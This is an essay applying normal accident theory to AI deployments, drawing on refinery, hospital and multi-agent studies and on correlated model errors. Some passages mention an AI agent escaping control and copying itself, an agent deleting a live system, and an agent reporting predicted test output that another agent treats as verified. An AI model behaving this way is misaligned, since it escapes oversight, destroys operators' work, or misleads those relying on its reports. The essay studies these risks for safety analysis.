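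In an older case, the inner workings of one part led to a surprising interaction. Adaptive controllers adjust their own settings while they run a machine. If conditions stayed steady for a long time, a controller had too little information to set itself correctly, and its settings slowly drifted until the machine suddenly started to oscillate. The oscillation gave the controller the information it had lacked, and the machine became stable again. Designers could not predict this because it happened only when the controller was running the real machine. To show that an AI system is prone to normal accidents, researchers need this kind of evidence about a model and its surroundings, not a count of the model's parameters.

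Many failures of AI models look more like Downer's epistemic accidents, in which an engineering belief turns out to be false. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. Like Boeing's test fuselage, the tool passed because the test differed from real use, though Boeing's mistake was more reasonable.

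### The reply that companies can control accidents

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, wrote their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet rather than a separate, superintelligent species. Their use of "normal" is unrelated to Perrow's. They argue that the companies that develop and deploy AI should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents, and that they usually have the motive and the means to do so.

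Companies have a commercial motive to keep AI from making too many mistakes, and regulators can step in where the market does not punish carelessness. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as an example. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and has the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit.

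The methods come largely from system safety and computer security. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and a circuit breaker stops the system when it crosses a set limit. Under the principle of "least privilege", an AI system gets access only to what its task requires. Developers can also make its actions reversible, monitor it and have it pass uncertain decisions to a person. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Maas, do not want to rely on a human who approves every decision. They expect that person to end up approving decisions without checking them, or the company to lose out to less careful rivals.

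Perrow might have welcomed some of these methods. Least privilege removes links between parts, and reversible actions add slack. But Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest using AI models to judge or supervise other models, which adds parts to the system. A supervising model trained on the same data as the model it checks may also miss the same errors, which would make it a weak safeguard against common-mode failure.

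The commercial argument is weaker for rare accidents. Car crashes happen often enough for regulators to compare companies, and it is usually clear whose car was involved. A company that neglected a rare catastrophic risk could go decades without an accident and look as safe as a competitor that spent far more on prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the market has worked badly for social media, where it is hard to trace harm to a company's algorithms.

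They also accept that their optimism about accidents might be wrong in three situations. Competition could become so intense that companies neglect safety. A company could be so powerful that its failure does enormous damage before the market can punish it, for example if one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device and deleted people's data. Or an AI agent could escape from even a minor company's control and copy itself. They exclude military AI. They therefore disagree with Maas less than it first appears, since he worried most about competition and war.

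It is also unclear whether companies use the methods they have for preventing accidents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that standard methods such as staged deployment and safety testing should reduce accidents significantly "when properly implemented", but that AI developers often prefer to "move fast and break things". The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) concludes that people detect incidents too late and that the capacity to respond "exists on paper only". These conclusions come from discussions rather than measurements, but they give reason to doubt that a motive and a method are enough to make companies prevent accidents.

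### AI failures as failures of design and responsibility

Researchers who apply system safety to AI look for causes of failure in the whole organisation around a model. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) examined several well-known failures and found that investigators rarely blamed the technology alone.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the test driver had been looking at a phone. Managers could review drivers' behaviour and warn them, but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal crash in Florida two years earlier, a Tesla on Autopilot had failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, and the driver did not react. The NTSB found that Tesla's method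 of checking whether drivers were paying attention was ineffective.

Several things failed together in each crash, which might suggest a system accident. But the companies knew the software would make mistakes, which is why Uber had test drivers and had given managers a way to check on them.

Kroll and colleagues extend this argument to disasters in general. They call it a misconception that events such as Three Mile Island and Challenger were "freak accidents" caused by unforeseeable interactions, and argue that people knew about the hazards but did not act. They see the same habits in AI companies, including constant rush, hostility to bad news and a tendency to push responsibility onto users. One of their examples is an algorithm for deciding which patients needed extra medical care. Its designers used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United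 States spend less on care for the same conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The designers had been concerned about bias, but did not realise that their choice of measure would cause it.

However, Kroll and colleagues also cite Perrow with approval. They write that designers would probably have changed a system if they had foreseen how it would fail, and that parts which work correctly can cause disasters through unforeseen interactions. This seems to conflict with their claim that the hazards were well known, but both can be true if people usually know the general hazard and not the exact sequence of events. A company could then guard against the hazard without predicting the sequence, as Leveson argued in reply to Perrow.

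Kroll and colleagues recommend that AI companies follow the model of site reliability engineering, the practice that large internet companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. For example, a service with a target of 99.9 percent availability can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up this "error budget", engineers can delay new features. Managers can often overrule them, but the agreement discourages this. The agreement is a practical answer to Maas's concern about conflicting goals. It works best for outages, which are frequent and easy to measure. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that safety is different because the goal is to avoid certain losses entirely.

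Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about organisations in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They compare AI developers with the organisations behind Three Mile Island, Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and warn that a company can comply fully with its safety procedures and still cause a catastrophe. Their title comes from Vaughan's account of how NASA grew used to damaged O-rings, so the paper supports her theory of organisations that drift towards failure more than Perrow's theory of interacting parts.

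### Describing the interactions in a particular deployment

Another objection is that the term "normal accident" explains nothing by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that an initial failure, its spread, the failure of a safeguard and the loss of any realistic way to recover each need their own explanation, and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole sequence. The paper does not discuss the term "normal accident", but the term fails to meet this standard. An article on the website AIhub makes a similar complaint about the phrase "autonomous behavior". If an AI agent deletes a company's live system, the phrase seems to explain what happened but distracts from the people who gave the agent permission, designed its training and approved its use.

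Some writers on AI have used Perrow's term loosely. Maas lists Challenger among the disasters to which people have applied the theory, and Bianchi and colleagues say that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined. Perrow counted neither disaster as a normal accident.

An invented example shows what a proper account would contain. An insurer uses one AI model to summarise claims, another to set payments and a third to flag unusual payments for staff. The supplier updates the first model, and its summaries become shorter and leave out customers' earlier injuries, so the second model sets higher payments. The third model compares each payment with other recent ones, which have also risen, so it flags none of them and the insurer pays the claims the same day.

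This could be a system accident, since an ordinary update combined with a weakness in the checks to cause a loss that nobody noticed in time. But if an engineer had warned that an update might do this, Hopkins would blame the managers who ignored the warning. If the insurer had held payments for a week while staff checked a sample, they might have found the error before losing any money. Describing the insurer's AI only as complex and tightly coupled would leave all these possibilities open.

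The objection does not refute the theory, and Perrow answered it himself by describing the failures at Three Mile Island one by one. Demanding a complete list of interactions before an accident would also be unfair, because he claims that nobody can produce one. Researchers can still describe in advance which parts of an organisation are connected and how long people would have to intervene. Without such descriptions, the general properties of AI justify a warning but not a prediction.

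### Four questions on which the sides part

The disagreements come down to four questions:

1. Can researchers measure complexity and coupling well enough to predict which systems will have more accidents?
2. Does using AI add unplanned interactions to an organisation and remove its slack?
3. Were the recorded failures of AI and other automated systems really system accidents, or did they have simpler causes?
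4. Can human oversight, backups and other safeguards contain AI failures before they do serious harm?

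## Whether complexity and coupling can be measured and predict accidents

In a footnote on page 97 of the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow conceded that he might have placed some systems on his chart of complexity and coupling based on a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. His example was air traffic control. It causes few accidents, so someone who believes the theory may assume that it cannot be very complex or tightly coupled, and then look for evidence of that. Perrow had developed his scheme by studying many of these systems, so he saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity". Leveson and colleagues quote the footnote in full.

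If Perrow placed systems on his chart according to how many system accidents they had, the chart is not evidence for the theory. A doctor who calls a patient frail because the patient keeps falling cannot then use frailty to explain the falls. The theory would also fit any accident record, because Perrow would place a system higher on the chart if it had many system accidents and lower if it had few.

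### What an independent measure needs

Perrow suggested examining systems that were not on his chart, defining complexity and coupling more rigorously, and moving systems already on the chart to different positions. Leveson and colleagues would classify each system by its actual design instead of its industry. They point out that Perrow put space missions among the complex, tightly coupled systems, although spacecraft designers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs. Researchers would also have to set their classification rules before looking at the accident record, and two people who applied the rules to the same plant should classify it in roughly the same way.

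Classifying the accidents needs similar care, because Perrow's two kinds differ only in whether anyone could have anticipated the sequence of events. An investigator who already considers a plant complex may be quicker to decide that nobody could have anticipated its accident, which would make the test circular again. The people who classify the accidents should therefore not know the plants' scores.

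### The chart and the accident record

Leveson and colleagues compared Perrow's chart with the safety records of several industries and found a poor match. He rated aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet commercial aircraft have very few accidents, and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He put mining and most manufacturing much lower on the chart, but mining has always been dangerous, and oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates.

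This comparison is partly unfair to Perrow. Leveson and colleagues count refineries and chemical plants as manufacturing, but Perrow put chemical plants in the same quarter of the chart as nuclear plants, so their high accident rates fit his theory. The comparison also lacks a common unit, because an airline's rate per flight, a mine's rate per worker and a weapon's rate per year in storage can't be compared directly.

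Perrow could also answer that he was predicting the number of system accidents, not the total number of accidents. Suppose a mine has 100 accidents a year, one of which is a system accident, while a chemical plant has 20, two of which are. The chemical plant has more system accidents, as his theory predicts, even though it has fewer accidents overall. The footnote supports this reading because it refers specifically to the frequency of system accidents.

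This is a good answer to the figures for mining, where a roof can collapse and kill people without any surprising interaction. But it makes the theory less useful to anyone who wants to know which industries are dangerous. It also means total accident rates can neither confirm nor refute the theory. To test it, researchers would have to classify the accidents in each industry by kind, and Perrow offered only a rough estimate of this for nuclear plants.

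### Wolf's refineries

Comparing plants within one industry avoids some of these problems, because they handle similar materials and face similar hazards. Frederick Wolf compared American oil refineries, first in a doctoral dissertation and then in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), which notes that there had been very few tests of the theory since 1984.

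Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, describes how Wolf measured complexity. He treated a refinery as a network made up of:

- units, which are the processes that transform the oil
- links, which are the pipes that carry raw material, products and waste
- nodes, where pipes and processes meet and where staff monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature

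He used these to calculate an index that estimated the largest number of states the refinery could be in. The number of possible states grows quickly as parts are added. Ten valves that can each be open or shut have 1,024 possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million.

Wolf found that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions. This is better evidence than Perrow's chart, because Wolf calculated complexity from the plant and not from its accidents. Sammarco points out that Wolf's complexity index works only for refineries and that Wolf tested the theory on a narrow range of accidents. Wolf's count of releases also mixes component failure accidents, such as a leak from a corroded pipe, with leaks that result from several interacting failures. Refineries with more pipes have more places to leak,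 so almost any theory of accidents would predict more releases from them.

Wolf (2002) looked more closely at coupling in *Normal accident theory validated*, a study of 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997, and found a relationship between a refinery's resources and its accidental releases (p = 0.01). If the two were unrelated, a relationship at least this strong would appear by chance about 1 time in 100. Wolf treated resources as a factor in coupling and suggested that managers can tighten coupling through their budgets. For example, a refinery that stops paying for spare pumps and extra operators has less slack, even though its chemistry has not changed.

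The result supports Leveson's view that people can choose how tightly to couple a system. It supports Perrow less strongly, because a refinery that is short of money may also postpone maintenance, and worn seals would then leak regardless of coupling. Hopkins could cite the same figures as evidence that bad management causes accidents.

In 2007, Wolf and Sampson reported evidence that complexity and coupling interact, which is closer to Perrow's claim about the two properties together. If he was right, added complexity should do more harm in a tightly coupled refinery than in a loosely coupled one. An explanation based on size alone would not predict that difference. However, the refinery studies cover only one industry, and they would be more convincing if other researchers repeated them elsewhere.

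### Sammarco's light switches

Sammarco, an engineer at a US government laboratory for mine safety, wanted to measure a system's complexity before it was built. Computers increasingly ran mining machines, and some machines had moved unexpectedly and injured or killed people. He took three of Perrow's signs of complexity (interconnections, common-mode connections and multiple controls) and looked for ways to count them in a diagram of a system's requirements.

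In such a diagram, each input or output is a point, and an arrow between two points shows that one depends on the other. He proposed 15 measures. One counts the independent paths through the diagram. Four points in a row have one path, while four points with many cross-connections might have five. Another counts the arrows leaving a point, because a point that affects many others is a possible source of common-mode failure.

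Sammarco tested them on a simulated office lighting system, which had sensors for movement, daylight and the door and adjusted the lamps automatically unless someone pressed a switch. Thirty-two volunteers used a simpler and a more complex version in three sets of tasks, and he varied the order to limit the effects of practice. They then rated on a five-point scale how predictable the system was, how easily they could see what it was doing and how usable it was. Sammarco combined these ratings with notes from observers who did not know the purpose of the study. He discarded the data from four volunteers who had given almost everything top marks although the observers' notes suggested otherwise.

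The remaining volunteers found the complex version much harder to predict. The median scores for predictability were:

| Set of tasks | Complex version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.42 | 4.38 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 4.95 |

Scores for the other two qualities also fell, though by less. Five of the 15 measures were correlated with the ratings.

The experiment supports one step in Perrow's argument, that complexity makes it harder for operators to understand what a system is doing. It does not test whether confused operators have more accidents, because nobody could have an accident with the simulated lights. It also does not test coupling, because all three signs that Sammarco counted are signs of complexity.

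The experiment also gives only weak evidence about which measures matter, because two versions and three sets of tasks make only six combinations, too few to separate the effects of 15 measures. Sammarco acknowledges that he tested one system on a fairly uniform group of people, most of whom had technical jobs, and that nobody can predict outcomes from the measures alone. Designers could still use this kind of count to compare two sets of requirements and choose the simpler one.

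### Hospitals

In *Improving Patient Safety in Hospitals*, Tamuz and Harrison (2006) used normal accident theory and high reliability theory to examine five common safety practices. One was having two people check each medication. Normal accident theory points to the risk that each will rely on the other, which is Sagan's point about extra guards. Another was computerised ordering, in which doctors enter prescriptions directly into a computer. This prevents many errors, but it also tightens the coupling between the doctor's decision and the patient's treatment, so a rare error can spread quickly. For example, if someone entered the wrong standard dose for a drug, the system could offer that dose to every doctor who prescribed it.

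These observations are useful, but they do not test the theory, because Tamuz and Harrison did not score hospitals for complexity and coupling or compare their accident rates. They reviewed existing research and drew examples from it. According to an earlier conference abstract (Harrison and Tamuz, 2005), the hospital examples came from interviews about how staff learn from medication errors. Interviews can show how a practice might cause harm, but they cannot establish how often it does.

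The work also suggests that a single score for a hospital would be misleading. A ward may be tightly coupled in how it orders drugs by computer but have plenty of slack in how it schedules physiotherapy, so a useful measure would have to apply to particular processes.

### The size of nuclear accidents

Another approach is to study the accidents themselves, as Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette did for nuclear power in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017). They ranked a large set of incidents and accidents partly by cost, and found that accidents costing at least 20 million dollars had become less frequent since the 1970s, with a sharp fall after Chernobyl. They estimated the rate since then at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or roughly one a year across the world's reactors.

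Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as all the other events combined. After Three Mile Island, the typical accident cost less, but the largest ones cost much more. Among the most expensive accidents, one that cost ten times as much as another was only three or four times as rare. The "dragon kings" of the title are disasters even larger than this pattern would suggest.

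The falling accident rate counts against reading Perrow as saying that people can do little to reduce accidents. The uneven costs fit his view that small failures occasionally grow into disasters, but they fit other explanations equally well, such as an ordinary earthquake or a careless company starting a disaster that then spreads. Chernobyl and Fukushima account for most of the costs, but Perrow did not regard either as a normal accident, so they are poor evidence for his theory. The statistics also do not measure complexity or coupling, so they cannot show whether simpler reactors are safer. They do provide an estimated accident rate, which neither Perrow nor the Berkeley researchers gave.

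### How ordinary interruptions can add up

Perrow's theory concerns failures that combine in unfamiliar ways. In *Disaster Dynamics*, Rudolph and Repenning (2002) asked whether a large number of familiar problems could also cause a disaster. They built a mathematical model, starting from Weick's study of the Tenerife collision.

On 27 March 1977, a bomb at Las Palmas airport forced two Boeing 747s, one from KLM and one from Pan Am, to land at Tenerife instead. The KLM crew then faced several interruptions, none especially strange: they were running out of permitted working hours, cloud was drifting over the airport, the runways were narrow for 747s, and messages from the control tower were garbled. The KLM captain began his takeoff without clearance while the Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway, hidden by cloud. The collision killed 583 people.

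In the model, an interruption is an unexpected event that stops people from finishing what they are doing. People know how to deal with each one, but doing so takes time and thought, and an interruption that they handle wrongly stays on the pile. The model has four main relationships:

| Quantity | How the model calculates it |
|---|---|
| Interruptions pending | Rises as new ones arrive and falls as people resolve them correctly |
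| Desired rate of work | Interruptions pending ÷ the time in which people want to clear them |
| Stress | Desired rate of work ÷ normal rate of work |
| Actual rate of work | Normal rate × an effect of stress that first rises and then falls |

Suppose a crew normally resolves 10 interruptions a minute and wants to clear 20 pending ones within a minute. Its desired rate is 20 a minute, twice its normal rate, so its stress is 2.

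The effect of added stress depends on how much stress the crew is already under. When stress is low, more of it makes people work faster, so the pile of unresolved interruptions shrinks and stress falls again. When stress is high, more of it makes people slower and more prone to error, so the pile grows and causes still more stress. Once the pile passes a tipping point, people resolve interruptions more slowly than new ones arrive, and they never catch up.

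Rudolph and Repenning tested the model by raising the rate of interruptions for a single minute. The simulated organisation recovered when they doubled the rate but collapsed when they raised it by 120 percent, even though the rate had returned to normal before the collapse. With a normal rate of 10 a minute, the difference was two extra interruptions.

They also let the rate vary at random around the same average. In one pair of runs, the organisation with less variation survived, while the one with twice as much coped for over 50 minutes and then collapsed within a few minutes. They then ran 1,000 simulations at each of 12 levels of variation. At the lowest level, organisations survived for between 78 and 15,000 minutes (more than ten days). These organisations differed only in luck, which is another reason not to infer much from a good safety record.

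The model gives coupling a more precise meaning than Perrow did. An organisation that normally works well below its capacity is far from the tipping point and can absorb a large shock. As its workload approaches capacity, this margin shrinks to nothing. Slack therefore depends on how busy people are as well as on the system's design, which supports Weick's view that a system's coupling can change with the situation.

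Researchers often recommend that people stop and rethink their assumptions when something unfamiliar happens. When the problem is too many familiar interruptions, however, more of them accumulate while people stop to think, so Rudolph and Repenning suggest following fixed rules instead. Climbers on Everest, for example, often agree to turn back at a set time however close they are to the summit. But at Three Mile Island, following the crew's rule against letting the pressurizer fill made matters worse. To choose between the two approaches, people would have to know which kind of trouble they were in, and stress makes that harder to judge.

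Another option is to reduce the load. One night, five aircraft were approaching a carrier and three of them had mechanical trouble. Officers eventually sent the one in the worst condition to an airfield on land. It ran out of fuel and its crew ejected safely. The others landed without incident. Other researchers had described the night as a breakdown of coordination, but Rudolph and Repenning think the decision may have prevented something worse than the loss of a 38-million-dollar aircraft.

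Rudolph and Repenning's simulation shows that a pile-up of ordinary problems could cause a sudden collapse, but not how often this happens. The result follows largely from two assumptions, that unresolved interruptions accumulate and that too much stress eventually makes people work worse. The curve linking stress to performance goes back to a 1908 experiment that gave electric shocks to mice in a maze, and critics doubt that the curve applies as widely as people claim. Rudolph and Repenning reply that it has better support for tasks under severe time pressure, which are the ones they modelled. Their model also leaves out unfamiliar events, so it adds a different route to disaster and does not test the one Perrow proposed.

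Rudolph and Repenning's work suggests that, before a collapse, the number of unresolved problems should keep rising while the rate of work first improves and then falls. Managers could measure both and watch for this pattern, though Rudolph and Repenning say that researchers must first check whether it appears in real organisations.

### What a test on AI would need

Nobody appears to have published a comparable measure for organisations that use AI and linked it to their accident rates. Williams and Yampolskiy proposed a scheme for scoring the coupling and complexity around an AI system, but the scores depend on the assessor's judgement, and they illustrated the scheme with examples instead of testing it against accident records.

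A proper test would need several kinds of data:

- a sample of organisations that researchers choose without regard to their accidents, so that it includes those that have had none
- a dated map of each organisation's AI systems, showing which ones feed into each other and which share a model or supplier
- the time between an AI system's output and its effects, and the time staff need to notice an error and reverse it
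- accidents and near misses, recorded by the same rules everywhere, and the number of tasks the systems performed
- the size, budget and hazards of each organisation, so that researchers can separate their effects from those of complexity and coupling

The map needs dates because an update can change the connections overnight. If researchers drew it only after an accident, they would probably look harder for connections in the organisations that had failed, and so repeat the mistake Perrow feared he had made.

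The sample would also have to be large. Suppose that 1 in 100 loosely coupled organisations has a serious AI accident each year, compared with 2 in 100 tightly coupled ones. Researchers would need about 2,300 organisations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference from one year of data. With a sample the size of Wolf's, 35 in each group, they would expect about two accidents in one group and three or four in the other over five years. A difference that small could easily arise by chance. Near misses would provide more cases, but an organisation that looks for them carefully will find more than a careless one, and so may seem more dangerous.

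## Whether using AI makes an organisation more complex and tightly coupled

Researchers have measured some of the things Perrow's theory depends on, such as how AI agents affect one another and how closely staff check the agents' output. Whether AI makes an organisation more complex and tightly coupled depends largely on where in its work the organisation uses it.

### One misread date in three arrangements

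Suppose a customer of a home insurer claims £6,000 for water damage under a policy that began on 5 March. The plumber's handwritten report dates the leak to 1 March, so the policy does not cover it. An AI model reads the 1 as a 7.

If the model only advises a clerk, it shows her a summary next to the scan of the plumber's handwritten report and recommends payment, but she decides. The model adds one step to the process without removing any slack, as long as she has time to read the report. If her manager triples her daily quota because the AI now does the reading, she will probably rely on the summary.

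The insurer could instead let the model decide and hold every payment for a day. If it receives 1,000 claims a day and its ten clerks can each check 40, a random selection has a 40 percent chance of including this one. Even then, the clerks will find the mistake only if they compare the decision with the plumber's report, because the model's own summary will match the decision.

Or the insurer could use a chain of AI agents. One agent reads the report and enters 7 March in the claim record. Another compares that date with the policy and approves the claim. A third looks for inconsistencies between the decision and the record and finds none. A fourth pays the customer within minutes. The date appears to have passed two checks, but both relied on the same misreading. The insurer's pricing agent also reads the record and raises the customer's premium. If someone later corrects the claim, the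 premium may stay wrong because nobody remembers that the two are connected.

| | Advice to a clerk | Decision held for a day | Chain of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compares the date with the report | The clerk, on every claim | Clerks, on 400 claims in 1,000 | Nobody |
| Time to stop the payment | Until the clerk decides | One day | Minutes |
| Where the wrong date ends up | In one summary | In the decision | In the decision, the consistency check and the premium |

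The chain is more complex and more tightly coupled than the other two arrangements. The wrong payment is still not a system accident, because one part failed and anyone with a diagram of the agents could have predicted where the date would go. The example shows how an organisation can lose its checks without noticing, and a more serious failure could then spread in the same way.

### Experiments on agents that work together

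Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents from large language models (LLMs). The teams attempted more than 200 tasks, including fixing software and answering research questions, and often did little better than a single agent. Six expert annotators helped to sort the failures into fourteen kinds:

| Group | Kinds of failure |
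|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's instructions; disobeying the agent's assigned role; repeating steps; losing earlier conversation; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Checking | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

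Cemri and colleagues cite Perrow and the research on high reliability organisations, but many of these failures, such as an agent disobeying its instructions, are faults in a single part rather than interactions in Perrow's sense. Withheld information and missing checks are closer to his theory, because they let one agent's mistake spread to another. Redesigning the teams and adding checks only partly helped. The models were from GPT-4o's generation, now more than two years old, so newer ones may well avoid some of the simpler mistakes.

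Later researchers found the insurer's problem in some of the same records. In one software task, an agent reported that it could not yet run a test because a program library was missing, and it added the output it expected. The planning agent treated this prediction as a real result and declared the repair verified. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a chain of agents had to estimate a probability and the later ones answered confidently without checking whether the earlier ones had found any evidence. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, so such mistakes are hard to notice, and the insurer's wrong payment would look like its other payments.

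The most detailed experiments on office work come from Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*. They built five simulated workflows, tested ten AI models in each, and analysed 1,158 runs in total. Each workflow had a rule that the agents were supposed to keep between them:

| Workflow | Failure | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Several service agents compensate one customer | Their payments together exceed the company's cap | 47 of 60 runs |
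| An agent investigates an incident that a powerful vice-president blames on a supplier | It wrongly blames the supplier | 24 of 120 |
| A discount request passes through summaries and records | The final email misstates whether anyone had submitted or approved it | 38 of 150 |
| A specialist agent answers a question for someone with limited permissions | Restricted information reaches that person | 70 of 90 |
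| The system chooses an agent to review a contract | The contract goes to a reviewer without the necessary evidence | 149 of 240 |

The compensation workflow is the clearest example of an interaction, because every agent could stay within its own limit while the total exceeded the cap, much as every part of the Mars Polar Lander met its specification. In the investigation workflow, the agents blamed the supplier in only about 2 percent of runs when the claim came from an intern instead of the vice-president. They also opened fewer records when it came from the vice-president. No model was the safest in all five workflows, so an organisation could not solve the problem just by buying the best one.

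The results show that current models can break a shared rule while each does something that looks reasonable by itself. The percentages do not show how often this happens in real companies. Ma and colleagues designed the workflows to expose the risks, and the compensation test included a customer who was trying to exploit the system. They also compared the models with each other rather than with human staff, who might have exceeded the cap as well.

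It is less clear that the results support Perrow's claim that nobody can foresee such interactions. Ma and colleagues had foreseen them, since they wrote down each rule before the test. They also repaired the workflows, for example by attaching a person's permissions to every request made on that person's behalf. They tested each repair in 20 new runs with one model, and the original failure recurred in 3 of the 100 runs in total. Leveson could cite this as evidence that designers can control interactions once they look for them. But an auditing agent reported a different problem in 30 of the repaired runs, although two of these reports were only leads. Perrow would have expected something like this, because repairing the known failures left others in place.

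All these agents worked for a single organisation. If the plumber's own agent sent the invoice, it would have different aims from the insurer's and might hold information that the insurer could not see. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares failures between such agents with the fourteen kinds that Cemri and colleagues found, and reports that some match none of the fourteen. Some of the fourteen, such as losing a shared conversation, no longer occur, because each agent keeps its own records.

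### How often different models make the same mistake

The insurer might use a second model to read the plumber's report. This works if the two models make different mistakes, but if both read the 1 as a 7, the insurer has a common-mode failure and only appears to have a backup.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33 percent. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

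Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for an organisation that wants two accurate models to check each other. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

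The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose the insurer's first model misreads 100 dates, and the second model reads 70 of these correctly and 30 incorrectly. If the two agree on 60 percent of the 30, then 18 wrong dates pass unnoticed and the other 82 show up as disagreements. If each model instead picked at random among three wrong answers, only about 10 would pass. The second model is still useful, but less so than if its errors were unrelated to the first model's.

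Random choice is also too simple a comparison, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A smudged 1 looks more like a 7 than a 3. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this in a study of 38 models on ten sets of questions. They took the cases in which at least one of two models was wrong, and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then estimated how often this would happen by chance, using the other 36 models to judge how tempting each wrong answer was. Their score for shared failure is:

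κ = (observed rate − expected rate) ÷ (1 − expected rate)

If two models give the same wrong answer in 30 percent of these cases and chance would produce 20 percent, κ is 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 0.125. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Tieman and Markou examined which pairs of models fail more independently. They compared the models' texts with a compression program, which saves space when two texts share patterns. The pairs with the most shared patterns had an average κ of 0.167. Those with the fewest had 0.086, which still means they shared more errors than chance would predict. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139, so an insurer could not pick an independent checker simply by looking for a model whose answers differ in meaning.

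Both studies used exam-style questions, so neither measures how often two models misread the same invoice. But both cast doubt on the common assumption that models from different companies are independent backups.

These measurements also strengthen the argument against relying on AI models to supervise each other in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025), which reports no experiments of its own. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) adds that agents may reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. This happened in one forecasting case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, where agents that criticised each other's answers dropped a correct minority view. The insurer would do better to have its second model read the scanned report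 without seeing the first model's answer.

Shared errors can also connect otherwise unrelated organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that used AI models to rank the same applicants for the same kind of job, with each firm interviewing the top quarter. When each of 20 firms picked one of the models at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Part of the difference is reasonable, because good models should agree on who is unqualified. But an applicant whom several models misjudge in the same way cannot get a second chance by applying elsewhere.

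### More output and less attention

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on coupling so far. It covers 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

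| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's number of pull requests roughly tripled, but it had only one and a half times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Reviewers approved most of the extra ones without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment doubled.

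The company did not assign AI tools to developers at random, so it is uncertain how much of the extra output the tools caused. In their more cautious estimate, He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and found that AI was associated with an increase of about 46 percent. The extra pull requests put pressure on reviewers regardless of what caused them.

Changes did not go through faster, so coupling did not tighten in the simplest sense. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to approval than others of similar size by the same author. The company still had time between writing code and using it, but for a growing share of the code, nobody used that time to look for mistakes. The insurer would have the same problem if its claims doubled to 2,000 a day while its clerks still checked 400. It would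 still hold every payment for a day, but the chance of a check would fall from 40 to 20 percent. In Rudolph and Repenning's model, people who already work near their limit can cope with fewer surprises, which suggests a further danger. Late in the study, the company also began to approve some pull requests automatically after an AI review, which removed the pause for human review for those requests.

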